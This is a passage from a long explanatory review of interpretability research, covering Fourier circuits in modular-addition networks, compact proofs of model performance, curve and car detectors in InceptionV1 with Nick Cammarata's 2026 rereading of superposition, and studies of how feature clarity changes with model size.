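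Call the half angle s. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron has a phase φ and an activation of ReLU(cos(s + φ)). It adds to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so the phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. If the phases cover the circle evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc) = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

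The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. The neurons work like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. A neuron's weights set the width of its rectangle, and the curve's value at the neuron's phase sets the height. Eight evenly spaced neurons would come within 18% of the peak score, and 32 would come within about 1%. The layer doubles the angle, but no single neuron does, and a description of one neuron's activations would not reveal the doubling.

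In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5% on average. They also trained 150 other networks from different random starting points. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. The doubled phase also fitted well at every frequency in 78 of those 100, so the cleanest version of the account describes about half of all the networks.

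A formula without the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) explained 98% of the variance in the trained network's scores, against 86% for the formula that included it. This was unexpected, because the factor should shrink every score towards zero when a and b sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their average falls near the centre. The mismatch arose because most neurons also contained a weak second wave, at twice the main frequency, which raised the correct answer's score when the main wave faded. An analyst who had kept only each neuron's largest component would have dismissed this wave as noise.

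### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues tested their account using a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). By this standard, a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with a short calculation. Without understanding the network, one can still prove its exact accuracy on a finite list of inputs by running it on all of them, but that proof is very long. One can also give a short proof that accuracy is at least zero, but that bound is useless. A proof based on an explanation must assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible, so gaps and mistakes lower the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

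Gross and colleagues tried this approach on 151 one-layer transformers that had no MLP layer and had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
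| The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Splitting the network into paths reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next step reduced computation only 16-fold and lowered the bound by 25 points, because the simplified picture of attention was not quite true. For proofs of the same length, the bound was higher in networks that matched this picture more closely.

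For the MLP layer, Yip and colleagues wanted an error bound they could calculate from the weights without running every pair of inputs. They proved that the relative error of the integral was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. Assuming that the integral is zero would give an error of 1. The true error was 0.03 to 0.05, so they proved that their account is better than that assumption, but not that it is as accurate as it actually is. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They had also not yet proved a bound on the complete scores.

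Approximation errors are a serious obstacle to using the method on deeper networks. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a row, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, even a correct explanation of a language model with dozens of layers might not yield a compact proof.

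Superposition among neurons would add to the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sketches how to build a compact proof from features learned by a second network, and derives the extra error when several features act on the same MLP neuron. It treats this error as a measure of how much the features interact.

### Clocks, pizzas and one algorithm or several

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described "the clock", because it adds angles like positions on a dial. It named the algorithm in Yip's networks "the pizza", because averaging two points on a circle gives a point inside it. The paper reported that very similar transformers could learn either one. The clock has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza needs only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily. If small changes in design lead to unrelated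 algorithms on a task this simple, each language model might need its own explanation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the differences are details of a single algorithm. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers to add two inputs, a and b. In every design, first-layer neurons received nearly the same kind of input, a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every set. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works similarly. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. The trained networks do this approximately, with neurons that respond in proportion to how close a candidate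 is. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks followed this pattern.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, disputes the clock explanation. They downloaded one of the original clock networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network. The researchers conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. However, an MLP that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, kept the two angles separate in four dimensions.

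Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. The approximate remainder theorem covers all of them partly because it leaves out most of how each layer does the computation. A formula can also fit a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. In Yip's networks, the clock's formula matched the scores better than the pizza's did, even though constant attention ruled out the clock's way of multiplying. Researchers could distinguish the two algorithms only by examining the weights and the neurons' inputs.

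### Extensions to other tasks and deeper networks

Complete or nearly complete explanations now exist for several networks similar to the original. McCracken and colleagues replaced every neuron's input with fitted waves in MLPs with up to four layers and kept 100% accuracy. Transformers were harder because neurons after the first layer often mixed waves in a and b with waves in a + b. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a Fourier algorithm in a network that reads its inputs one after the other, and confirmed by intervening on the weights that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies the algorithm uses.

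Newer work also explains how training arrives at the solution. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. The winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how well its input and output phases happen to line up. The trained neurons then produce the answer by something like a majority vote. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such theories describe the weights as waves from the outset, and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

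Modular addition and shuffling a set of objects are both group operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the Fourier account to study how networks learn group operations in general. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that earlier accounts of this task did not fully explain the networks' behaviour. It supports its own account with shorter proofs of tighter bounds, so compact proofs can show which of two plausible explanations is more complete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), which covers subtraction, multiplication and polynomials, notes that exact analysis is difficult where no analytical algorithm exists.

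Whether a network counts as explained depends on the standard of success as well as the task. For *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an explanation must make it possible to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as testing it on random inputs. ARC managed this for a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, deriving its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. It more or less succeeded with a 32-parameter network, but failed with a 432-parameter one that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of that network's 16 neurons do, such as tracking the largest number so far, but most of the others had dense connections that it could not explain. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has more than 220,000 weights, so size alone does not determine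 how hard a network is to understand.

### What language models lack

The modular addition network performed only one task, so each part of it either helped with addition or contributed noise, and researchers could tell which by ablating it. In a language model, neurons that help with arithmetic may also help the model predict many unrelated kinds of text.

It also helped that the right mathematics, the Fourier transform, already existed. An idealised neuron that follows cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 14 responds most strongly when the sum is 0, 8, 105, 16 or 97, a list that looks arbitrary unless one thinks of waves. This supports the view that some apparently polysemantic neurons can be understood with better tools. No one has an equivalent of the Fourier transform to try for most of what language models do, such as choosing a natural phrase.

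The network also did not need superposition, since its 512 neurons carried only ten important directions, with about 50 neurons for each. It therefore tests whether researchers can explain neurons that work together, but leaves open whether they could explain neurons shared by many features. Even a one-layer language model, of the kind researchers later studied with sparse autoencoders, has far more to represent.

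Nanda and colleagues could check their account on all 12,769 inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passages, so claims about a language model must be tested on a sample or proved without checking every input. Finding such proofs is slow even for the small networks. Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and think it will need automated tools to be of practical use.

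## Image classifiers: the first circuits and their re-examination

Researchers explained parts of InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet data set, by examining its neurons one at a time. They could not match it to known mathematics, as they had with modular addition, because nobody has a formula for recognising a car. Two examples from InceptionV1 also persuaded many researchers that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to publish both examples, withdrew them in October 2026.

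### A network made almost entirely of neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each layer covers the image with a grid and has the same set of neurons, also called channels, at every grid position. Leaving out a few pooling and rescaling steps, neuron j at position p has the activation

a_j(p) = ReLU(b_j + Σ W_ji(d) a_i(p + d))

The sum runs over the neurons i of the previous layer and over the offsets d in a small window around p. With a 5×5 window, 25 weights connect each pair of neurons. With a 1×1 window, the formula describes the first half of a transformer's MLP layer. InceptionV1 has no attention. If MLP neurons are hard to read simply because they are nonlinear units with thousands of learned weights, InceptionV1's neurons should be just as hard to read.

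It also has no residual stream, so each layer receives only the outputs of the previous layer's neurons. Its neurons therefore have to store information as well as compute with it, whereas a transformer's MLP neurons can rely on the residual stream for most of the storage.

### Reading curves and cars from the weights

The best-understood neurons in InceptionV1 are its curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of them in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, reports that such neurons appear in every vision model the team explored in detail.

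The weights show how these neurons work. Each one takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer, with a 5×5 grid of weights connecting each pair of neurons. When an early and a late curve detector have similar orientations, the weights are positive along the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The late neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Suppose five grid positions lie on the curve, each with a weight of 0.3, and the late neuron's bias is −1. If a complete curve drives the early detector to 1 at all five positions, the late neuron outputs ReLU(1.5 − 1) = 0.5. If a fragment does so at only three, the output is ReLU(0.9 − 1) = 0.

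Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Three concern what makes a neuron fire: images optimised to excite it, the photographs that excite it most, and artificial drawings of curves. They also rotated photographs and saw one detector stop firing as the next began. Finally, they examined the weights leading into the neurons, and the later neurons that use them, such as circle and spiral detectors.

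In the last and most demanding test, the researchers replaced the learned weights with ones they wrote by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit. A vague or incomplete explanation would have produced a circuit that didn't work. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they matched approximately across a range of radii and orientations. But the trained network has many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand. Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that some rare stimulus other than a curve might make the neurons fire.

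Besides curve detectors, which might have been expected, the team found neurons that nobody had predicted. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. In deeper layers, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other for three layers before later neurons combine them into a detector for either direction.

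A car detector in layer mixed4c is similarly readable. It combines earlier detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and its weights make windows excite it at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues considered claims about circuits falsifiable because editing those weights should change the detector's behaviour in predictable ways. *Curve Detectors* states the larger hope that researchers could in principle reverse engineer the whole network if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits.

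### The cat-and-car neuron and the hidden car

Two discoveries complicated the reverse engineering. One was a neuron, usually written 4e:55 (number 55 in layer mixed4e), that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these things had something in common, but rejected the idea because the images they had optimised to excite the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

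Neurons with several meanings multiply the work of interpreting a circuit. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret one connection without the others.

The other discovery came from following the car detector one layer further. The next layer had no equally clean car neuron, and the car detector fed a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. The mixing looked useful, not just a failure to separate cars from dogs, because the network had already learned a pure car neuron before mixing its signal with others. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so a later layer could still tell which one was present, and the network would save neurons.

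Representing a car across dog neurons works only if a later part of the network recovers the car. Suppose a car raises each of four dog neurons to 0.5, while a dog of any one breed raises only one of them to 1. A later neuron that adds all four receives 2 from a car and 1 from a dog, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. If nothing later recovers the car, its weak activation of the dog neurons is just a small error in each.

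### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his re-examination on 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). His main objection to the hidden car is that "nothing reads that combination." He adds that this was the only such circuit the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no second published example with the right shape.

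雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology news report on the essay, describes how his team reached this view. They used automated agents to trace how strongly later neurons depended on the supposed dog neurons, and to ablate connections and see what changed. The team concluded that these neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. Dogs dominated the old optimised images because ImageNet contains so many of them. The neurons' output feeds into both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

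On either account, cars activate these neurons and later car neurons depend on them. Under superposition, the later neurons would need the pattern across the whole group to identify the object as a car. On Cammarata's account, they use the group's "faces the camera" signal and get the kind of object from other neurons. An ablation could distinguish the two accounts by removing whatever separates a car from a dog within the group while keeping the signal that cars and dogs share. This should damage car recognition only if the group encodes cars in superposition.

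He also reverses the earlier conclusion about 4e:55. According to 雷峰网, his team finds that it detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the nose of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower its activation. He argues that the old method, which searched for whichever image gave the highest activation, relied on whiskers and fur as shortcuts, again because the training photographs are full of animals. His new method keeps the search close to the activations that real photographs produce.

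This account is plausible but less secure than that of the curve detectors. Cammarata has argued that optimised images once misled the field, and this account relies partly on a better version of the same tool. It isn't obvious why furry legs should count as a V. The evidence from round objects also needs care, because 4e:55 is a ReLU neuron and outputs zero whenever its input is below zero, so the next layer receives the same value for a wheel as for a blank wall. Plain drawings of Vs, with no fur or headlights, would be a more direct test, and so would a hand-written circuit like the one for curves.

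Some neurons respond to things that have no single shape in common. Cammarata proposes that they develop through "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and extends to related things. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs photographed in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Somebody who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron incoherent. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they had also extended to related things.

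This account conflicts with superposition, because a network that combined features based only on lack of interference would not favour neighbouring ones. But a chain with enough links can connect almost anything. To rule this out, raters who didn't know which groupings were real would need to find the trained neurons' groupings more natural than random ones. And a neuron for flowers, dogs and broccoli is hard to use in an explanation of a circuit, even if its history makes sense. According to IBTimes UK's summary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a similar objection, that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

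### The retrained InceptionV1

The deepest layers of the original network were the hardest to interpret. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and 雷峰网 gives the old estimate as 5%. Cammarata now blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look even harder to interpret.

To test this, he retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He rates 99–100% of the new network's last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. He describes the rest of the network as broadly legible, both at this size and in versions he trained at other sizes.

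If the rating is right, it is the strongest part of his case. Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons, but the retrained network had to learn the same photographs and was no larger than the original. A shortage alone therefore can't explain why the original was so hard to interpret.

The rating is Cammarata's own. He presents it in what he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and his summary of the result cites no scoring rule or independent raters. "Easily interpretable" describes how a neuron looks to a person, which corresponds to the least demanding of the four standards of success. Cammarata has put the network online, so outsiders can check his impression.

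Both the network and the tools for examining it have also changed since the 2020 verdict. 雷峰网 reports that the new tools alone made the original InceptionV1 much more legible, while Cammarata acknowledges that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers. Both changes apparently matter, but a single percentage can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, raters would have to score both networks with both sets of tools.

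The last layer of a classifier may also be an unusually easy place to find neurons with clear meanings. In the original InceptionV1, this layer has 1,024 neurons, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so training could come close to giving each category its own neuron.

An experiment on an earlier layer removes that advantage. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so all information had to pass through the narrow layer. He found ten interpretable neurons with broader functions, whereas superposition would predict neurons that mix unrelated features. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for separate angles.

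The basic toy model of superposition used independent features, and a network gains nothing by merging those. Curves at neighbouring angles are similar, so a network short of space can merge them and lose only the exact angle. Elhage and colleagues saw similar merging in toy networks with correlated features. The curve experiment suggests that networks short of space merge closely related features. It is weaker evidence about unrelated features, and a language model must represent many of those.

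### Evidence that other directions work better than neurons

Other studies of image models have found that neurons are a poor unit of analysis. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, between the most important neurons and the most important principal components of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of activations, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

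Principal components did better than neurons on two measures of completeness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, and in a user study of interpretability. They also strongly affected the network's function. Dey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using neurons as the basis for explaining networks like AlexNet.

Part of this advantage is automatic. If two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, their first principal component holds 90% of the total variance, while either neuron alone holds 50%. The top few principal components always account for at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, whether or not the network is interpretable. The user study is more informative because the mathematics does not guarantee that people will find high-variance directions easier to understand. Cammarata's 99–100% figure is not supported by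 this kind of evidence.

The AlexNet result does not show superposition, though. Taking principal components only changes the coordinates, which cannot separate features in superposition. If the components are easier to interpret than neurons, the likelier reason is that AlexNet's features are not aligned with its neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. AlexNet is also older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it lacks the improvements that made his retrained network interpretable. Repeating the user study on his retrained network would test his claim far better than studying another old network.

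Sparse autoencoders give a more serious reason for doubt, because they can find more features than there are neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers, which are widely considered legible, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. A list of neurons had therefore missed some features even where single neurons were easy to name. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata counters that the features he obtained from autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons did. Both findings could be true, since an autoencoder may find a missing curve orientation and still describe many other features badly.

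Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also start from the observation that single neurons are often interpretable but many represent several unrelated features. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Cammarata's company Goodfire, describes image models in which colours lie on a smooth surface in activation space, arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A researcher could fully understand a neuron that responds to dark reds and still learn nothing about this surface, just as studying one curve detector does not show that its family covers a circle.

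Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also quotes two sceptics of the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the overall picture.

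### From images to language

InceptionV1 shows that training can produce nonlinear neurons whose meanings and weights people can understand, even in a network that nobody designed to be interpretable. It has no residual stream, so its neurons must carry forward everything that later layers need. This puts them under more pressure than MLP neurons to represent several features each. If they can work without superposition, it is more plausible that a transformer's MLP neurons also work without it, as Linsefors expects. But she argues that the compression happens in the residual stream, so understanding InceptionV1 cannot show that people can read the connections between a transformer's layers.

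A language model also has far more to represent than InceptionV1. It scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, compared with InceptionV1's 1,000 categories, and it must represent facts, grammar and topics that don't visibly resemble one another. Explanations of its behavior may involve many more parts at once. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many active neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

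The tools used to study image classifiers are harder to transfer to language models than the ideas. Because pixel values are continuous, a computer can adjust an image gradually until a neuron fires, and a researcher can draw a curve and rotate it by ten degrees. Neither method carries over directly to text, which consists of discrete tokens. Researchers can also recognise a V or a wheel at a glance, but if a neuron helps predict a word several tokens later, the passage that activates it may give no obvious sign of this.

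Cammarata's rereading therefore removes an old reason to expect superposition in language models, but it provides no direct evidence about their neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to his essay, aims to provide that evidence by studying language models themselves.

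## Comparing models of different sizes: do small networks lack crisp features?

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network has clean features that are hard to see because they are packed together. But a small or weak network might not have clean features at all. Its units would then be hard to interpret under any method of analysis, so researchers would need to study a better network instead of improving their tools.

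### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes Olah's theory of how interpretability changes as models become stronger. Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah drew interpretability against model strength as a curve that starts high, because the simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each input. The curve then dips because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones that only roughly match. Stronger models form crisp concepts, so the curve rises again until about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people.

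Suppose a weak image model cannot yet recognise bicycles. It might have a unit that responds to a combination of thin lines, circles and grey pavement, and so fires on most bicycles but also on prams and railings. The network never computed a bicycle feature, so no change of coordinates would uncover one.

Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. InceptionV1 was also the better classifier, but it has only 6.8 million weights, about a ninth of AlexNet's roughly 60 million. The curve is about capability, and size is only a rough proxy for it.

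The alien end of the curve matters less for small networks, but there is a little evidence about it. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* records a similar prediction by the safety researcher Rohin Shah, made before he had seen Olah's. He guessed that even systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people can understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes a test in which Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had grandmasters learn some concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess program, by solving board positions without verbal explanations. The grandmasters got better at solving the positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts, though it is hard to tell how completely.

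Researchers had explained parts of InceptionV1 and of a one-layer transformer, but they could not explain tiny networks that classify handwritten digits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested that superposition might make the MLP layers of these networks hard to explain, but also that small models might simply lack "crisp abstractions".

The team studied digit classifiers with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. It looked for a dictionary, which is a learned set of directions with only a few active on any input. Many of the features it found were templates for particular ways of drawing a digit, and they raised the score of the matching digit. The team had thought it might also find features for parts of digits, such as loops and edges, but it saw none.

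It was unclear whether these templates were the network's own features or just clusters of similar images. If a network had exactly 40 features, the error should fall steeply until the dictionary had 40 entries and then level off. The team found no such bend. They got a low error only by using about as many features as there were images in the data set or by letting many features be active at once. This could be because the network had no crisp features or because the method for finding them was poor.

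### What each account predicts

| As the model grows | Superposition | Small models lack crisp features | Neurons were legible all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Stay mixed while features outnumber neurons, though common features may gain their own | Start confused and become clear | Are clear at every size, with narrower meanings in larger models |
| Directions in activation space | Are clear even in small models, where they beat single neurons | Are unclear in small models and become clear later | Are seldom clearer than neurons |
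| Features a dictionary recovers | Are clear at every size and more numerous in larger models | Are vague in small models and clear in larger ones | Add little to a list of neurons |

Most studies that vary model size look at single neurons. This is a poor way to distinguish superposition from a lack of crisp features, because a larger model has more neurons but also learns more features. If the number of neurons grows tenfold, superposition predicts less crowded, clearer neurons when the number of features grows fivefold, but more crowded, less clear ones when it grows twentyfold.

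Directions are more informative than single neurons for testing whether small models lack crisp features. If a small model has crisp features in superposition, the right direction should be much clearer than any single neuron. If it has no crisp features, even the best direction should be unclear.

### Sparse probing across the Pythia family

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia language models for more than 100 known features, such as "this text is French". The models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and share a basic design and training data. For each feature, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from a layer's MLP activations. They limited each probe to k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how few neurons were enough.

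They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases it detects):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but this was mainly true of features such as programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons representing parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, and the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons for some of the simplest features of the text.

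Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Models may learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss, so rarer features get their own neurons only in larger models. A larger model can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for all words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting online.

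Feature splitting can make a larger model score lower on a probe with the old label, even when its features are crisper. Suppose a small model has a neuron that detects capitalised words perfectly, for an F1 of 1, while a larger model has a neuron that detects only capitalised abbreviations. If half of all capitalised words are abbreviations, the larger model's neuron detects capitalised words with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is only 0.67.

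Even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had some neurons with an apparently clear meaning. Ablating a single French neuron, out of roughly 12,000 neurons in the model, raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one French neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold, perhaps because many more neurons in the larger model help with French. The French neuron in the smallest model shows that a small network can have a crisp feature. The claim that small networks lack crisp features can therefore hold only for particular features, such as rare facts, and not for small models as a whole.

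The same study also found some of the best evidence for superposition among MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security" but not either word alone. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but when they ran more text through the models, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Three neurons in one layer all fired on "social security", though each also fired on unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

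Short phrases are well suited to superposition. Only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so two such features are never active at once, and a network can overlap them with little risk of confusion. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also fitted this explanation. They had large input weights and strongly negative biases, and a negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless several of its inputs are active together.

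This finding is a problem for Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are free of superposition. However, a probe shows only that the sum of three neurons carries the information. To show that the network itself uses superposition, researchers would need to find a later layer that reads the sum. Cammarata says this step was missing in the hidden car case.

A feature can involve several neurons without being in superposition. "Athlete" could be the union of separate neurons for different sports. Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers can recognise a union because only one of its neurons fires for each athlete. This test doesn't work for a combination such as "living female soccer player", where three neurons with clear meanings should all fire together. The "social security" neurons fit neither pattern well, because each one also responds to unrelated phrases.

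Probing is a biased test of the crisp-features account because researchers can probe only for features they have thought to label. It can show that a small model has some crisp features, but not how much of the model's remaining activity is confused.

### Dictionaries from language models of different sizes

Anthropic's early work on language models covers some of that remaining activity, because dictionary learning does not start from a list of labels. In a one-layer transformer, features tended to fire in simple situations, often on a single token, and to predict plausible next tokens. The last layer of an eight-layer model had similar features, while its middle layers had more abstract ones, such as a feature for conflicts between people. In models with billions of parameters, many features responded to the same concept in several languages.

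The small models' features were therefore simpler, but not obviously vaguer. This is weak evidence, because the team looked for particular kinds of features in the eight-layer model and did not compare random samples across sizes. Also, dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can yield features that look interpretable.

Even if neurons or features become clearer with size, a larger model may be harder to explain as a whole. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger ones generally need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

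### Nine vision models and 130,000 answers

The largest human study of this question, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found no benefit from scale. It tested 767 units from nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. Some of the models were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

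More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The researchers had two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make more human-like decisions, which may mean they use more human-like features. Larger models also have more units, so they should need less superposition. Yet workers scored about 80% on all nine models when the examples were real photographs. They scored slightly lower on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not easier to interpret.

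This is evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve, at least for single units. It is weaker evidence against crisp features in general, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not test other directions. A large model could have clearer concepts that do not line up with its units.

The choice of units also complicates the comparison between designs. Many newer image models have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, much like a transformer's residual stream. The study sampled some units from these sums, where there is less reason to expect features to line up with single units. This could have put some newer models at a disadvantage compared with GoogLeNet, which has no skip connections. The sampling does not explain the result for the vision transformers, because all of their units came from MLP layers.

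The 80% score was also for the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme images. The stronger image still activated the unit more than 99% of images did, but scores fell sharply. They fell close to chance when the examples were computer-optimised images. Units that were easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder one. The workers could recognise a unit's extreme cases but understood much less about its ordinary behaviour.

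### One image model over a 300-fold range of sizes

Zimmermann and colleagues compared models that differed in design and training as well as size. Cammarata came closer to changing size alone by training versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found all of them broadly legible, though single neurons in smaller versions responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

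"Car" is broader than "sports car" but just as crisp, so this result fits neither superposition nor the dip in Olah's curve. If shortage led to superposition, the smaller versions should have combined cars with unrelated things, and if it led to confused concepts, their neurons should have matched no concept well. When Cammarata narrowed a single layer from 480 neurons to 10, he likewise found broader but still interpretable neurons.

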